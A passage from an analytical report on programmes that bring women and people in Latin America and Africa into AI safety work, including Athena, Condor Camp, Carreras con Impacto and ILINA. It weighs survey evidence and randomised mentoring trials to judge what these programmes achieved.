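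Women may face bias after they enter the field. Between November 2023 and March 2024, volunteers from Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI and similar organisations surveyed people who work in AI about belonging, pay, misconduct and everyday slights. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analysed 796 complete responses and found large disparities, with worse experiences among underrepresented groups. Respondents came largely through those same organisations, and the paper warns that people who cared about the subject were more likely to answer. Only 239 respondents (30 per cent) said they were men, although the paper puts women at 22 per cent of the AI workforce. If women with bad experiences were especially keen to respond, the survey overstates the gap. It also covers AI as a whole, where alignment researchers are a tiny minority.

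Women in AI safety are likely to be isolated because there are so few of them. Men outnumbered women nine to one in AE Studio's 2024 sample. At that ratio, if teams formed at random, a woman on a team of six would have about a 59 per cent chance of being the only woman. If women were 30 per cent of the field, close to their share of recent MATS applicants, the chance would be about 17 per cent. One woman with five years in AI safety research commented on the announcement that she was often the only woman at lab meetings and workshops, and very often the only one not married to one of the men there. She did not mind this but thought it could easily put others off. She had also noticed far more women among people who had joined in the previous two years, which fits the rising share of women among MATS applicants.

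The same researcher gave the most specific account of romantic approaches. For a while, she wrote, it felt as if every senior researcher she asked for mentorship tried to date her instead, then avoided her when she said no. She said most of them were respectful, but the pattern seriously damaged her career. That is understandable, because employers in the field rely so much on a trusted colleague's endorsement. The gender ratio makes the problem worse even if every man behaves politely. Suppose that each man in a group of 90 men and 10 women asks out one woman in the group each year. Each woman then has to answer nine invitations a year on average, compared with one in a group with equal numbers. Other commenters said that such complaints were common in AI safety, but nobody seems to have measured how common.

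Evidence on family obligations comes from outside AI alignment. *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022), a randomised trial of programmes for women entering the Polish technology industry, found that a lack of professional contacts held back mainly women who lived outside big cities or had caring responsibilities. Athena's twenty hours a week from home are easier to combine with children than a full-time fellowship in Berkeley. The programme's week away is harder, and Short's announcement offered help with travel costs but not childcare.

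### What the first fellows' answers can show

Short surveyed the fellows before, during and after the first round and described their feedback as positive overall. Some fellows went on to MATS and other AI safety programmes, though she did not say how many. On Athena's website, a fellow says she feels much more confident about applying for jobs, and a mentor, Adría Alonso, says the programme brings in some competent researchers who might not otherwise have entered the field. Athena chose these comments to attract applicants, so they give little idea of the typical fellow's experience.

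When Short appealed for money for the second round, Neel Nanda asked what evidence she had of the first round's counterfactual value. He pointed out that fellows who went on to MATS might have got in anyway. Short answered that she had not asked fellows about this directly and was not sure a survey was the best way to find out. The closest question she had asked was whether Athena "will offer distinctive advantages or methods for entering the alignment field" that fellows could not find elsewhere. Ten said yes, one said to some extent, and one said the programme was good but so were other AI fellowships.

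These answers cannot settle Nanda's question, because a programme can be distinctive without changing anyone's career. A fellow might say that she had never found such a supportive group of women elsewhere, and still have been strong enough to enter MATS without Athena. Another might say that other fellowships were just as good, even though none of them would have accepted her, in which case Athena made the decisive difference to her career. Fellows also had to predict what the programme "will" offer, and few could have tested that prediction on employers by the time they answered.

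Athena's effect is harder to estimate because the programme looked for women with technical experience who already wanted to do alignment research, and such women had a better chance than most of getting into another programme. Short could make a rough comparison by tracing the women she interviewed and turned down. For now, reports from fellows and mentors make it plausible that Athena helped some people, but don't show how many.

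### Arguments for and against a women-only programme

Short offered several reasons for the programme, which readers on the EA Forum debated at length. One was that more women would bring more varied ideas, on the premise that diverse teams find more innovative solutions. This argument also depends on women bringing different and useful ideas to alignment in particular. In support, Short linked to a 2014 *National Geographic* article about male scientists who had overlooked women's needs, for example when testing drugs and seat belts. A critic replied that women scientists may well understand women's bodies better, but that AI systems are neither male nor female, so the examples have little relevance to a subject such as interpretability.

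The researcher with five years' experience doubted that a person's background makes any difference to work on how neural networks function. She thought it could help a great deal with questions about people, such as how to train a model when the humans who rate its answers disagree, or what a meaningful test of a widely used model should cover. Another commenter suggested that any benefit might come from women's fields of study, since more women than men train in biology and psychology. If so, Athena should favour applicants from those fields. Short encouraged people with unusual backgrounds to apply but required research or technical experience. The argument from ideas therefore supports recruiting women for some parts of alignment much better than for others.

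Short's second argument, about retention, depends on the premises that the field's culture drives capable women away and that time spent among other women makes them more likely to stay. She relied on two studies from 2008 for the second premise. Cox and Fisher studied an all-female group in a software engineering course and found that its members enjoyed the work and outperformed the all-male groups. Kahveci studied a programme for women in science, mathematics and engineering and reported a stronger sense of community among participants.

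The critic read both studies and found that the first covered 7 women and the second 74. Neither had a control group or random assignment, and in both the researcher took an active part in what she was studying. The larger study mainly found that participants liked the programme and said it had made them more likely to do science. Its only concrete example of a student changing subject was a move from biology to exercise physiology. The critic also followed Short's link for the claim that women in public office make better policy for families, and found an Oxfam quotation with no research behind it.

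Short replied that she regretted giving these papers so much prominence. She had meant them as additional insight, not proof, and her argument rested on the interviews. She added that small samples do not show that the problems are absent, and that people could judge the programme by its results. A reader then invited her to say in advance what would count as success or failure. She does not seem to have done so. A stated target would have made the later survey much easier to interpret.

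The critic was right that the studies were weak support, since enjoying a course is poor evidence that someone will stay in a field. But the critic would have accepted a more modest argument, that some women prefer programmes for women and that offering one would help recruitment. There is at least some sign of this preference. One reader wrote that Athena was exactly what she had been looking for, and Short later said that many people had asked about a second round because they wanted to apply.

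Several commenters argued that the field needs every able person it can get, so if its culture puts off able women, a programme that brings them in will add researchers. They preferred this to arguments that depend on women thinking differently from men or on diversity being valuable in itself. The weak point is the premise that it needs every able person, since the field has plenty of willing applicants and too few people to train them. Athena adds most if its mentors would not otherwise have taught anyone, or if its fellows are better than the people who would have taken their places.

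One objection to restricting the programme by sex is that men with no contacts in the field cannot apply, though they have much the same problem as women with none. The critics of what they called demographic favouritism thought this unfair, particularly if employers already lean towards women. With 13 places in the first round, Athena took very little from men, who can apply to every mixed programme. A more practical objection is that the restriction addresses some of the barriers that Short named better than others. It clearly reduces isolation, at least for a few months. It does less about unwanted approaches from senior men, because Short did not restrict mentors by gender, and nothing about the culture of the workplaces that fellows go on to join.

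One reader of the discussion wrote that long essays against a small project for women would discourage her from starting one in AI safety or EA. One of the critics replied that people should not suspend their usual standards of evidence because a cause is appealing.

### Trials of mentoring for women in other fields

Economics has better evidence on mentoring. From 2004 to 2014 the American Economic Association ran a two-day workshop called CeMENT every other year for women in junior posts at universities where promotion depends heavily on research. Groups of four or five participants, with one or two senior women economists, spent about an hour on each participant's work, and panels of mentors discussed publishing, grants, tenure and family life. More women applied than the association could take, so it grouped applicants by research area and chose participants at random within each area.

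*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) compares 202 women who won a workshop place in the draw with 163 who did not, four to fourteen years later. Of the women who missed out, 28 reapplied and attended a later workshop. The paper therefore groups the women by the result of their original draw, and scales up the differences between the groups to allow for these 28.

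| Outcome | Average across the sample | Effect of the workshop (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74.0% | +11.0 points (5.6) |
| Tenured or tenure-track job at a top-100 institution | 28.2% | +15.9 points (5.7) |
| Tenure at a top-30 institution | 8.8% | +6.9 points (3.5) |
| Tenure at a top-50 institution | 12.6% | +9.3 points (4.1) |
| Tenure anywhere | 55.1% | −5.3 points (5.9) |
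| Tenure at an unranked institution | 18.6% | −12.0 points (4.9) |
| Job outside academia | 23.3% | −9.5 points (5.3) |
| Publications before tenure | 7.3 | +1.6 (0.6) |

The two-day workshop kept more women in academic careers and helped some of them get tenure at better-ranked institutions, but it did not increase the number with tenure overall. These conclusions count only effects that are at least about twice their standard errors, which are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The results are impressive for such a short workshop, but somewhat uncertain, because several effects only just meet that threshold and a study that examines this many outcomes will sometimes find an effect by chance.

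Political scientists tested a workshop with the main features of CeMENT and found much smaller benefits. *The Effects of a Women's Mentoring Workshop on Career Outcomes* (2026) reports a trial by the American Political Science Association with 191 women in three cohorts, the first in person and the others online. Participants praised the workshop, said it had made them more confident and planned to submit more work to leading journals. Two years later, they had a stronger sense of belonging in the profession, but there was no lasting improvement in their publications, grants or the rank of their departments. Results were no better for the cohort that met in person or for women who kept meeting their groups. Enthusiastic feedback like that from Athena's fellows can therefore come from a programme that has no measurable effect on careers.

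The trial does not rule out every useful effect. For 33 of 35 outcomes, the researchers could exclude an effect as large as 15 per cent of the measure's full range. On a yes-or-no outcome that means 15 percentage points, more than the 11 points by which CeMENT raised women's chances of holding a tenured or tenure-track job. The political scientists suggested that their closer matching of participants and controls might explain the different results, and that CeMENT's true effects might be nearer to zero. But CeMENT also chose its participants at random, so looser matching makes its estimates less precise without pushing them in either direction.

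The Polish trial resembles Athena more closely, because it tested months of individual mentoring for women trying to enter a technical field. Dare IT, a social organisation, paired women with senior women in technology for four months of sessions, with particular emphasis on making contacts. Mentors picked the candidates they wanted, and Athey and Palikot then randomised among those candidates. A year later, 46 per cent of the women without a mentor had technology jobs, and mentoring raised that figure by 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.7. It also added about 53 LinkedIn connections per woman, an increase of 23 per cent.

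The benefit was 26 points for women in small towns and 3 points for women in Warsaw. The difference is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, but it makes sense if mentors supply contacts that people in a big city can find for themselves. This suggests that remote mentoring in alignment may most help women who live far from the Bay Area and London.

Athey and Palikot also tested an online course without mentors, which cost $15 per participant. Women completed six assignments set by people in the industry, then a final project to show employers, such as the design of a mobile app. The course raised employment in technology by 11 percentage points from a base of 27 per cent. It worked better for women with less than five years' professional experience, while mentoring worked better for those with more. Many of Athena's applicants are early in their careers, so a finished piece of research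 to show employers may matter as much to them as their mentor's introductions.

Poland's technology industry employed about 250,000 people in 2021 and was growing fast, whereas alignment has far fewer junior jobs for mentees to move into. A smaller Australian trial, *Mentoring for women economics students*, looked at an earlier stage, when students choose whether to continue with a subject. It found that students with a mentor were about 13 percentage points more likely to continue with economics, but the estimate is very imprecise because the trial had only 88 students.

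The trials give reason to expect that sustained individual mentoring helps some women enter a technical field, but less reason to expect much from a short workshop. None of them compared a women-only programme with a mixed one. The women in the control groups had no place on the programme, so the benefits could have come from the mentoring, the company of other women, or both.

Athena could choose by lottery among equally strong applicants, as CeMENT did, but a single round would be too small to show much about the programme's effect. If 55 per cent of the fellows and 40 per cent of the women who lost the lottery found alignment work, the difference would be 15 points. With 13 women in each group, its standard error would be about 19 points. Matching the precision of the Polish mentoring trial would take about 150 women in each group, or twelve rounds of Athena at its first-round size.

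## Condor Camp and Carreras con Impacto: camps and courses for students

Condor Camp and Carreras con Impacto ("Careers with Impact"), two organisations in Latin America, worked with university students who were mostly new to AI safety, whereas Athena looked for women who already had research or technical experience. Condor Camp ran camps of about a week for small groups of Brazilian students. Carreras con Impacto taught hundreds of Spanish speakers online and then mentored a few of them through a project. Both began with global catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics and nuclear war, so AI was only part of what they taught.

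### Condor Camp in Brazil

Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer who had worked on criminal justice reform, conceived Condor Camp as a research project at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA. According to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, Carmen Medina took over as director after a pilot and a year of experiments. Rethink Priorities stayed on as fiscal sponsor, receiving grants on the camp's behalf.

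In June 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $301,197 for Condor Camp. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp summer program for Brazilian students* (2024) describes a second grant, of $652,465. The two grants total about $954,000, more than ten times what Athena is known to have raised.

The third camp gives the best idea of whom Condor reached. It covered AI safety and took place in Mexico City from 10 to 15 February, almost certainly in 2024. FGV's *Condor Camp*, an article by the Brazilian university Fundação Getulio Vargas, reports that seven of the 17 places for Brazilians went to students at the university's School of Applied Mathematics. Students took classes on alignment and governance, heard from people working in the field, and drafted projects to finish at home. They also attended the Latin American EA conference. Two people from earlier camps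 returned, one as a mentor and one as a facilitator.

Two fifths of Condor Camp's places went to students from one elite school in Rio de Janeiro, FGV, which left out most of Brazil. This was more or less deliberate, since Condor wanted exceptionally talented students and listed missing them among its main risks. But students at an elite school do not necessarily come from rich families, and all seven FGV students held scholarships. *1 year update on impactRIO, the first AI safety group in Brazil* mentions at least two projects that pay all the costs of students living in the city, usually science olympiad medallists who grew up in other parts of the country.

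The Condor Initiative, the organisation behind Condor Camp, also supported impactRIO, a group that opened in July 2023. Eleven of impactRIO's organisers and members applied to the camp and five got in. That is a much higher acceptance rate than MATS's, though these applicants had an unusual advantage because impactRIO ran courses based on BlueDot's alignment and governance curricula. Six other students who heard about the camp from impactRIO also got places, and one person from the group went to Athena.

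A week of talks cannot teach anyone to train a neural network, so the Condor Initiative and ML4Good, which runs technical courses in AI safety, held a ten-day bootcamp for people in Brazil and nearby countries who could already write some code. *ML4Good Brasil applications open* advertised fast progress in deep learning and an introduction to governance and the field's research agendas. Eight people from impactRIO applied and three got in.

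### What the Brazilian students did next

Condor surveyed its second group of students after twelve months and its third after six, and 70 per cent replied. When Condor Camp later appealed for money on Manifund, the crowdfunding site that Athena also used, it reported these results for its alumni:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| In an AI safety position | 4% |
| Engaged in AI safety research | 23% |
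| Working on AI safety community building | 25% |
| Shifted towards an AI safety career | 32% |
| Found the camp very helpful for their career | 47% |
| Agreed that the camp contributed to their progress in AI safety | 76% |
| Thought similar outcomes unlikely or very unlikely without the camp (latest camp only) | 82% |

Condor did not give the number of people behind each percentage, but the 4 per cent probably represents one or two people. Its examples of AI safety positions were a research assistant at GovAI, a governance research centre, and a fellow at SPAR, a part-time research programme. Two people would be 4 per cent of about 50. But if both camps were the size of the Brazilian group in Mexico City, a 70 per cent response rate would have produced only about 24 replies, and one person would be 4 per cent of those. Condor may have counted alumni of all its camps in some rows and only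 survey respondents in others.

If the 32 per cent refers only to respondents, the true share could be anywhere from 22 per cent, if none of the people who didn't reply moved towards AI safety, to 52 per cent, if all of them did. It is probably closer to 22 per cent, since people who have lost interest in a subject have less reason to answer a survey about it.

"Shifted towards" a career may also mean only a change of plans. The students were undergraduates, and six or twelve months is too short for most of them to have finished a degree and found a job. Both the low share in AI safety positions and the 32 per cent are therefore weak evidence of whether the camp worked. A survey of the same people in 2026 would have been much more informative.

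Condor asked about its counterfactual impact, which Athena had not done directly. If it asked the 17 Brazilians at the third camp and 70 per cent of them answered, the 82 per cent represents about ten people. They had to imagine a year without the camp, and they were answering the organisation that had taken them to Mexico. Still, the result is believable, because Condor tried to choose students who were new to the field, and impactRIO could list only about five Brazilians who worked on AI safety full time, so a student in Rio who missed the camp had few other people to learn from.

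Two of the students wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability and started a class on it at FGV. Both are easier to check than survey answers, and they brought the subject to students who never went to a camp.

### The camp in South Africa

In November 2024 Condor tried the same model in South Africa. It planned seven full days of career workshops, classes, exercises and project work for 22 students, and hoped that AI Safety Cape Town, a local organisation, would support them afterwards. It had committed $50,000 of its own money and asked donors on Manifund for $25,000, of which it received $656, according to Medina's account on the site.

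Twenty-four students attended, and Medina reported spending $61,004, or about $2,540 each. But the costs she itemised add up to about $66,400, or nearly $2,770 each. By either figure, the camp cost about half as much per person as Athena, which combined a week away with two months of mentoring.

Eight of the 24 applied to entry-level programmes, such as Impact Academy and Anthropic's fellowship. All eight passed the first screening and two went further, but Medina did not report that anyone won a place. Two students worked on evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute through AI Safety Cape Town. Six set up AI safety groups, four at the University of the Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch. Medina described these groups as the first at South African universities.

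In both Brazil and South Africa, about a quarter of the students went on to do community building, and far fewer took a research post. New groups can reach people a camp would never reach. But if most of their members also become organisers, the number of people who want to work on AI safety will grow much faster than the number who are able to do so.

Condor also asked students before and after the South African camp what barriers they faced to a career in AI safety. The reported percentages imply that 25 people answered both times, one more than attended. The ratings of the camp imply only 18 respondents, because the seven students who gave it a middling score made up 38.89 per cent. If only those 18 answered the second questionnaire, the results look quite different, as the last column shows.

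| Barrier | Before the camp | After, as reported | After, if 18 people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 (60%) | 8 (32%) | 44% |
| Funding | 5 (20%) | 10 (40%) | 56% |
| Networking | 11 (44%) | 9 (36%) | 50% |
| Uncertain career path | 11 (44%) | 8 (32%) | 44% |

Medina took the falls in the last two rows as a sign that the camp had helped students make connections and see a way forward. With 18 respondents, however, worry about networking would have risen slightly and uncertainty about careers would not have changed. The only two results that hold under both readings are that fewer students worried about what they didn't know and more worried about money.

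The camp itself may have caused the second change. Students who had seen a career in AI safety mainly as a subject to learn may have found out that the next steps are unpaid projects, competitive fellowships and perhaps a move abroad. On this reading, they worried more because they had a more accurate picture of the career. Condor had budgeted $8,000 for grants for student projects after the camp, but Medina's breakdown of the spending lists no such grants.

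Students gave the camp an average overall rating of 4.71 out of 5. The average was lower, at 4.06, when Condor asked them to compare it with other programmes for talented students. As with the political scientists' workshop, enthusiasm is a poor guide to effects on careers, so the applications and the new groups are better evidence of the camp's effects than its ratings.

### Araujo on organising in poorer countries

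Araujo had already described why a young person in a poorer country might be unable to act on an interest in AI safety. In 2023 he set out what he had learnt from Condor Camp and from talking with dozens of organisers in low- and middle-income countries. He wrote quickly, and much of his evidence came from conversations, but few other people had seen the problem in so many places.

He divided the previous year into three periods. In the first, which lasted until November 2022, funding for experiments was easy to get, and organisers started projects in many countries. Most of them presented AI as one of several threats to future generations. It was hard to interest people in these threats in places where poverty and illness were obviously urgent, so Araujo and others talked about how an unlikely disaster could damage things people already cared about, as COVID had damaged schools, health services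 and economies.

When FTX collapsed, its grants disappeared, and other funders became slower and more cautious. Araujo thought experimental projects suffered most, and many projects in poorer countries were experimental.

The third period began in March 2023, when ChatGPT and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had made concerns about AI familiar. Brazil's national news was soon covering even the risk of human extinction from AI. Organisers could now talk about AI without first explaining EA, and Condor Camp focused more on AI safety.

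#### Family finances and career risk

Funding resumed during 2023, but some of the organisers had moved on. Araujo explained that young people in poorer countries more often help pay their family's bills. Even those who are comfortable for now may feel, as he often did, that they have only a few chances to succeed and cannot interrupt a career or live with uncertainty for long. When a grant arrived months late, the person meant to use it had sometimes taken another job or no longer wanted to depend on such an unstable field.

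The usual route into alignment requires this kind of patience. A student whose parents rely on her wages could be as able as Max, in Asya's account, and still have to turn down the internship he paused his degree for. A travel grant would not solve her problem, because she would need to know that a salaried job would follow the internship, or at least that she would have enough money to support her family until she found one.

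Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The South African students' answers fit Araujo's account, since twice as many of them worried about money once they knew more about the field. But Condor asked about funding in general, so students may have been thinking about grants for projects rather than their own living costs.

#### What professors told students

Araujo had heard reports from Brazil, India and Mexico that professors and other experts were warning newcomers, including Condor participants, that AI safety was unscientific and resembled a doomsday cult. He thought these warnings put some people off. The collapse of FTX made the warnings more persuasive, as did scandals over racism and sexual harassment involving prominent people in the community.

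Such a warning probably does more damage in Recife than in Berkeley, where a student can go and meet several professional alignment researchers. A student in a city with no alignment researchers has only the professor's word and some websites, and may need that professor's reference for graduate school.

Universities can also obstruct a group directly. In mid-2024, impactRIO's university said it disagreed with the group's existence and temporarily withdrew all support. Reputation may not have been the cause. The group's director blamed paperwork, because the permission students thought they had obtained had not reached all the relevant people. Members who wanted to do safety research also could not find an adviser for it at the university.

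Araujo expected professors to become more receptive as AI entered the mainstream. But he warned that so many groups now wanted officials' attention that one amateurish meeting could persuade a ministry to listen to somebody else. He advised organisers to start with something small, such as helping a few colleagues learn, to get early criticism from experienced people, and to try to influence policy only later.

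#### Would the best students leave anyway?

Araujo also raised two objections to his own work. One was that the most talented students would find opportunities abroad without help, so a camp for them would change little.

Such people do often leave, as Gates's interviews with researchers who had studied in India suggest, but moving abroad doesn't necessarily lead them to work on alignment. Most of Gates's interviewees worked in rich countries, and more than half had not heard of AI alignment. A camp could change what a student works on after emigrating, even if it didn't affect whether she emigrated. This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because a student who joins an American AI laboratory today is very likely to hear about alignment soon after arriving.

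The objection is most serious for a programme that selects students as Condor did. An olympiad medallist at the best mathematics school in Rio already has a good chance of studying abroad. A slightly weaker student at a provincial university has fewer alternatives, so a place at a camp might change her life more, though she would be less likely to get a research job afterwards. Condor could have studied this trade-off by following up with rejected applicants, but it does not seem to have done so.

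#### Could outreach speed up AI instead?

Araujo also objected that outreach might supply workers to the companies that safety researchers worry about. He had met people who were convinced by AI safety arguments, emigrated to train on fellowships, and ended up doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. At one EA conference, at least three people told him that they wanted to work on "AI apps". He admitted that the boundary between safety and capabilities research is often unclear, since interpretability research can also help improve models.

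How much harm this does depends on what these people would have done otherwise. Some FGV students were already taking a degree in data science and AI, and impactRIO knew of dozens of talented people in Rio already doing research on AI capabilities. Recruiting from this group adds few people to the industry and may draw some towards safety. The objection is stronger for a student of pure mathematics or law who would never have gone into AI without the camp.

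Condor's published results do not include the number of alumni who went into capabilities work. Perhaps one or two alumni are in AI safety positions, so even a few in capabilities work would outnumber them. One of Araujo's readers thought organisers could worry less about alumni going into capabilities work because AI was already advancing so fast. Araujo agreed in part, but still thought careless outreach could send people in useless or harmful directions.

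### Carreras con Impacto's recruitment funnel

Carreras con Impacto also began in person, with one programme in Mexico and another in Colombia in 2022, for about $90,000 in total. Someone close to the organisers estimated that about eight participants had changed career or won a grant from an EA organisation because of the programmes, which works out at roughly $11,000 each. For 2023 the organisers wanted $200,000 to work partly online, and hoped to raise the number of these career changes and grants to 20.

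Open Philanthropy's *Carreras con Impacto mentorship program and online courses* records a $189,000 grant for mentoring and for Spanish-language courses on global catastrophic risks.

The new version had two phases. The first combined an eight-hour introduction to choosing a high-impact career with a 16-hour, eight-week course on catastrophic risks. Students could then propose a project, such as a research paper or a policy proposal. In the second phase, the students the organisers selected spent at least ten hours a week for 14 weeks on their projects, with a mentor's help. *Carreras con Impacto* (Malagón, Alvarado and colleagues, 2024) reports how many students reached each stage, from application to finished project.

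| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to the online courses | 1,449 | |
| Accepted | 351 | 24% |
| Completed | about 236 | 67% |
| Project proposals | 62 | 26% |
| Projects accepted for mentoring | 10 | 16% |
| Projects on AI | 3 | 30% |

The courses had plenty of applicants. They drew about two thirds as many applications as MATS did for summer 2026, although a short online course is a much smaller commitment and attracts more casual interest. The organisers turned away nearly 1,100 applications and later 52 of the 62 proposals, and more advertising would not have helped those students. The organisers did not explain how they chose, so it is hard to know how many of the rejected students were unsuitable and how many would have got in with more teachers and mentors.

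About 174 of those who finished a course did not propose a project. Some had probably learnt what they wanted to know. Others may have been unable to commit to ten hours a week for more than three months, and the published description mentions no stipend.

Only one of the three AI projects was technical alignment research. In it, Fernando Avalos partly replicated work that uses dictionary learning, a method for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Ana Sofía Jimenez studied what Latin America could learn from European law about protecting biometric data, and Jose Gelvez studied an American scheme to give more researchers access to computing power. The other seven projects included a library on epidemics, a podcast about catastrophic risks and a nutrition strategy for children in the Indian state of Bihar.

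Carreras con Impacto recruited students to work on several risks, not only alignment, and let them choose. Most students with accepted projects chose risks other than alignment, and the 1,449 applications led to only one technical alignment project, a very small number for alignment outreach. A programme that wants alignment researchers would need a narrower focus from the start, like the one Condor Camp later adopted, and would probably attract fewer people.

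One reader congratulated the organisers on how many women took part. Judging by first names, an imperfect method, eight of the ten people with projects were women, but only one of the three who worked on AI was. This difference could easily be chance with so few people, though it resembles the pattern in MATS applicants' research interests.

### What the mentored students said

Malagón and colleagues reported that 63.6 per cent of the mentored students would not otherwise have learnt about catastrophic risks or how to compare the importance of different problems, and that 72.7 per cent would not otherwise have carried out their project. These percentages correspond to seven and eight students out of eleven, but the report lists only ten projects. Two students may have shared a project, or one may have left before the end.

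The second answer is less impressive than it looks. The students designed these projects in order to apply to the programme, so we would expect most of them not to have done the same work without it. The counterfactual impact depends on whether they would have done something equally useful with the time. The first answer is more informative, because it suggests that the courses reached people who had no other contact with the subject. Miguel Alvarado, one of the organisers, added that most applicants came from outside EA.

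Neither question was about careers. The report also includes a score of ten out of ten from the students for how safe, respected and free to speak they felt. Students who have just finished 14 weeks with a mentor are unlikely to give harsh ratings, and the 52 people whose proposals were rejected did not take part in this survey. An organiser could learn more by asking those 52 a year later whether they had carried out their projects anyway.

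Avalos's case shows how hard it is to credit one programme with a career. He is the clearest example of someone who went from Carreras con Impacto into the field, and ML4Good accepted him afterwards. But his EA Forum profile, which he opened in November 2023, also lists an introductory EA course, an online AI safety course, an EA conference and career advice from 80,000 Hours, any of which might also deserve credit.

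### What teaching in Spanish changed

Carreras con Impacto's applications show that many Spanish speakers will apply for such a course, and that EA had not already reached most of them. They do not show how much of this was due to the language, because the courses were also online and offered help with choosing a career, which appeals to students with no particular interest in catastrophes. An organiser could separate these effects by advertising the same course in Spanish to some universities and in English to others.

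Language probably matters, because a student can read English well enough to follow the field's forums and still hesitate to use it to disagree with a stranger. *¿Por qué escribir en español?* ("Why write in Spanish?"), an essay on the EA Forum, argues for original writing in Spanish as well as translations, so that people can discuss these ideas in relation to their own countries.

A reader in Madrid, who was taking a BlueDot course, agreed. She had found almost nothing in Spanish beyond the basics. When she explained AI safety to colleagues in Spain and friends in Colombia, she had to rework the concepts as well as translate the words. She also thought EA's foreign appearance made academics and professionals resistant. If she is right, writing in Spanish would help with reputation too, because a professor in Bogotá could judge the arguments by reading work from colleagues in the region.

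Another reader saw a risk that two separate communities would form, with the English-speaking one having far more money and decision-making power. Students who learn the subject in Spanish still need English at the next stage, when they apply to MATS or look for a mentor at an AI company. Carreras con Impacto addressed this by publishing its students' projects in both languages. Most final presentations were in Spanish, but some students chose English so that more people could follow. Teaching in Spanish therefore makes the first step easier and postpones the need for English, which is useful as long as courses also prepare students for the change.

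### The organisations and their alumni by 2026

Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City have both closed, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher, who called them its two best-known programmes. Condor's closure is surprising because it came within about two years of a $652,465 grant, and the camp does not seem to have published its reasons.

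It is less clear what happened to Carreras con Impacto. In August 2024 it was looking for money for the next year and planning a research training programme with Mexico's national university, UNAM. Alvarado also promised the results of a second group of mentored students within about a month. Those results were not among the posts on Malagón's EA Forum page in April 2025, and the organisation does not appear in the 2026 survey, though the survey's coverage of Mexico is, by its own account, thin.

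At least four of the nine board members listed by the Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) are alumni of the two programmes. Juan Belieni and João Lucas Duim went through Condor Camp, and Avalos and Gelvez through Carreras con Impacto. A group of organisers launched the network in June 2025. *LANAIS (Latin American Network for AI Safety) kick-off*, their announcement, described the region's efforts as often isolated and underfunded, and promised a directory of people and organisations, career guides and events. Avalos and Gelvez also co-founded a Colombian group, probably the one now called AI Safety Colombia. Avalos became a research engineer at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which studies catastrophic risks in Spanish.

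These people stayed involved for a year or more after their programmes ended, which is better evidence of lasting interest than a survey answer. But they are the visible successes among several hundred students, and, as in South Africa, they are known mostly for organising. Nobody seems to have published how many alumni now do alignment research.

Araujo became a research manager at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the 2026 survey lists him among Latin Americans who work at institutions in rich countries. Its author thinks that the region's programmes still mostly send people abroad because no Latin American university has a technical alignment lab. A commenter who had looked at early careers in Chile similarly thought that people strongly prefer to work on local problems, but that most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain or the EU.

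A Brazilian who does alignment research in London is a success for the field as a whole but also a loss for organisers in Brazil, because the next group of students will have one fewer person to advise them. Brazil had only about five full-time alignment researchers in 2024, so each departure made a noticeable difference. People who leave could reduce the loss by continuing to mentor students in Brazil remotely.

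Dependence on foreign money makes local institutions harder to build. The 2026 survey estimates that Open Philanthropy has given roughly $800,000 to AI safety programmes in the region. That figure must either be too low or leave out some of the broader grants, because the two grants for Condor Camp and the one for Carreras con Impacto add up to about $1.14 million. A field with one main funder can shrink very quickly if that funder changes its mind. The survey adds that universities and other local bodies are wary of seeming to serve an American philanthropist's agenda, which gives them a reason not to take over the costs.

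The most active community is now in Buenos Aires. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has a couple of hundred members, according to the survey, and runs courses with BlueDot and weekly workshops where people reproduce recent safety papers in code. Its members have published on how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning and on using debate between AI systems to supervise them, often through hackathons run by Apart Research. The hub also offers a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend, so people are paid while they find out whether they can do the research. Condor Camp and Carreras con Impacto gave students an introduction but left most of them to pay for the next step.

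## The ILINA Program and the Cape Town fellowship: research posts in Africa

Two African programmes, like the Buenos Aires hub, pay people to do research. The ILINA Program admits only Africans, who work on a project part-time and mostly from home. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship brought ten people from eight countries to Cape Town for three months in early 2026.

### How ILINA came to focus on AI

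Cecil Abungu, a lawyer who studied in Nairobi and at Harvard, coordinates ILINA while doing a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. ILINA first ran in 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended a $294,000 grant to Abungu for a research fellowship on EA and longtermism, open to students and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. This fellowship is almost certainly ILINA.

In 2024 ILINA still invited applications from people interested in animal welfare, pandemics or AI, including technical alignment (The ILINA Program, 2024). Undergraduates could take a seminar from June to August, either in Nairobi or online. Fellows attended the same seminar, then spent at least 20 hours a week on a project until late November, with a mentor and $3,500.

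By 2025 ILINA's website, *ilinaprogram.org*, described the program as a platform for Africans to learn about AI safety, do research on it and take action. For 2026 ILINA offered a governance track and a technical track, and no longer suggested animal welfare as a topic. It may have moved towards AI for the same reason as Condor Camp, which had already done so after ChatGPT made the subject familiar.

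ILINA has mainly taught governance. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* lists nine classes on AI safety governance and three on social science research methods for 2025. The first class covers what a computer is and how to write simple code, so that a law student with no technical background can follow the rest. Later classes deal with companies' safety policies, audits of AI systems, control over computing power, and who should pay when AI causes harm. One class covers both whether AI could be catastrophic and whether people overstate the danger, which is sensible because students' professors may have told them that AI safety is a doomsday cult.

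Someone who finished this seminar could write usefully about AI law but could not yet train or inspect a neural network. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing on an EA opportunities board, asked applicants to the 2026 technical track to already know Python and have quantitative skills. So ILINA has probably added more people to AI governance than to alignment research.

### What ILINA's fellows study

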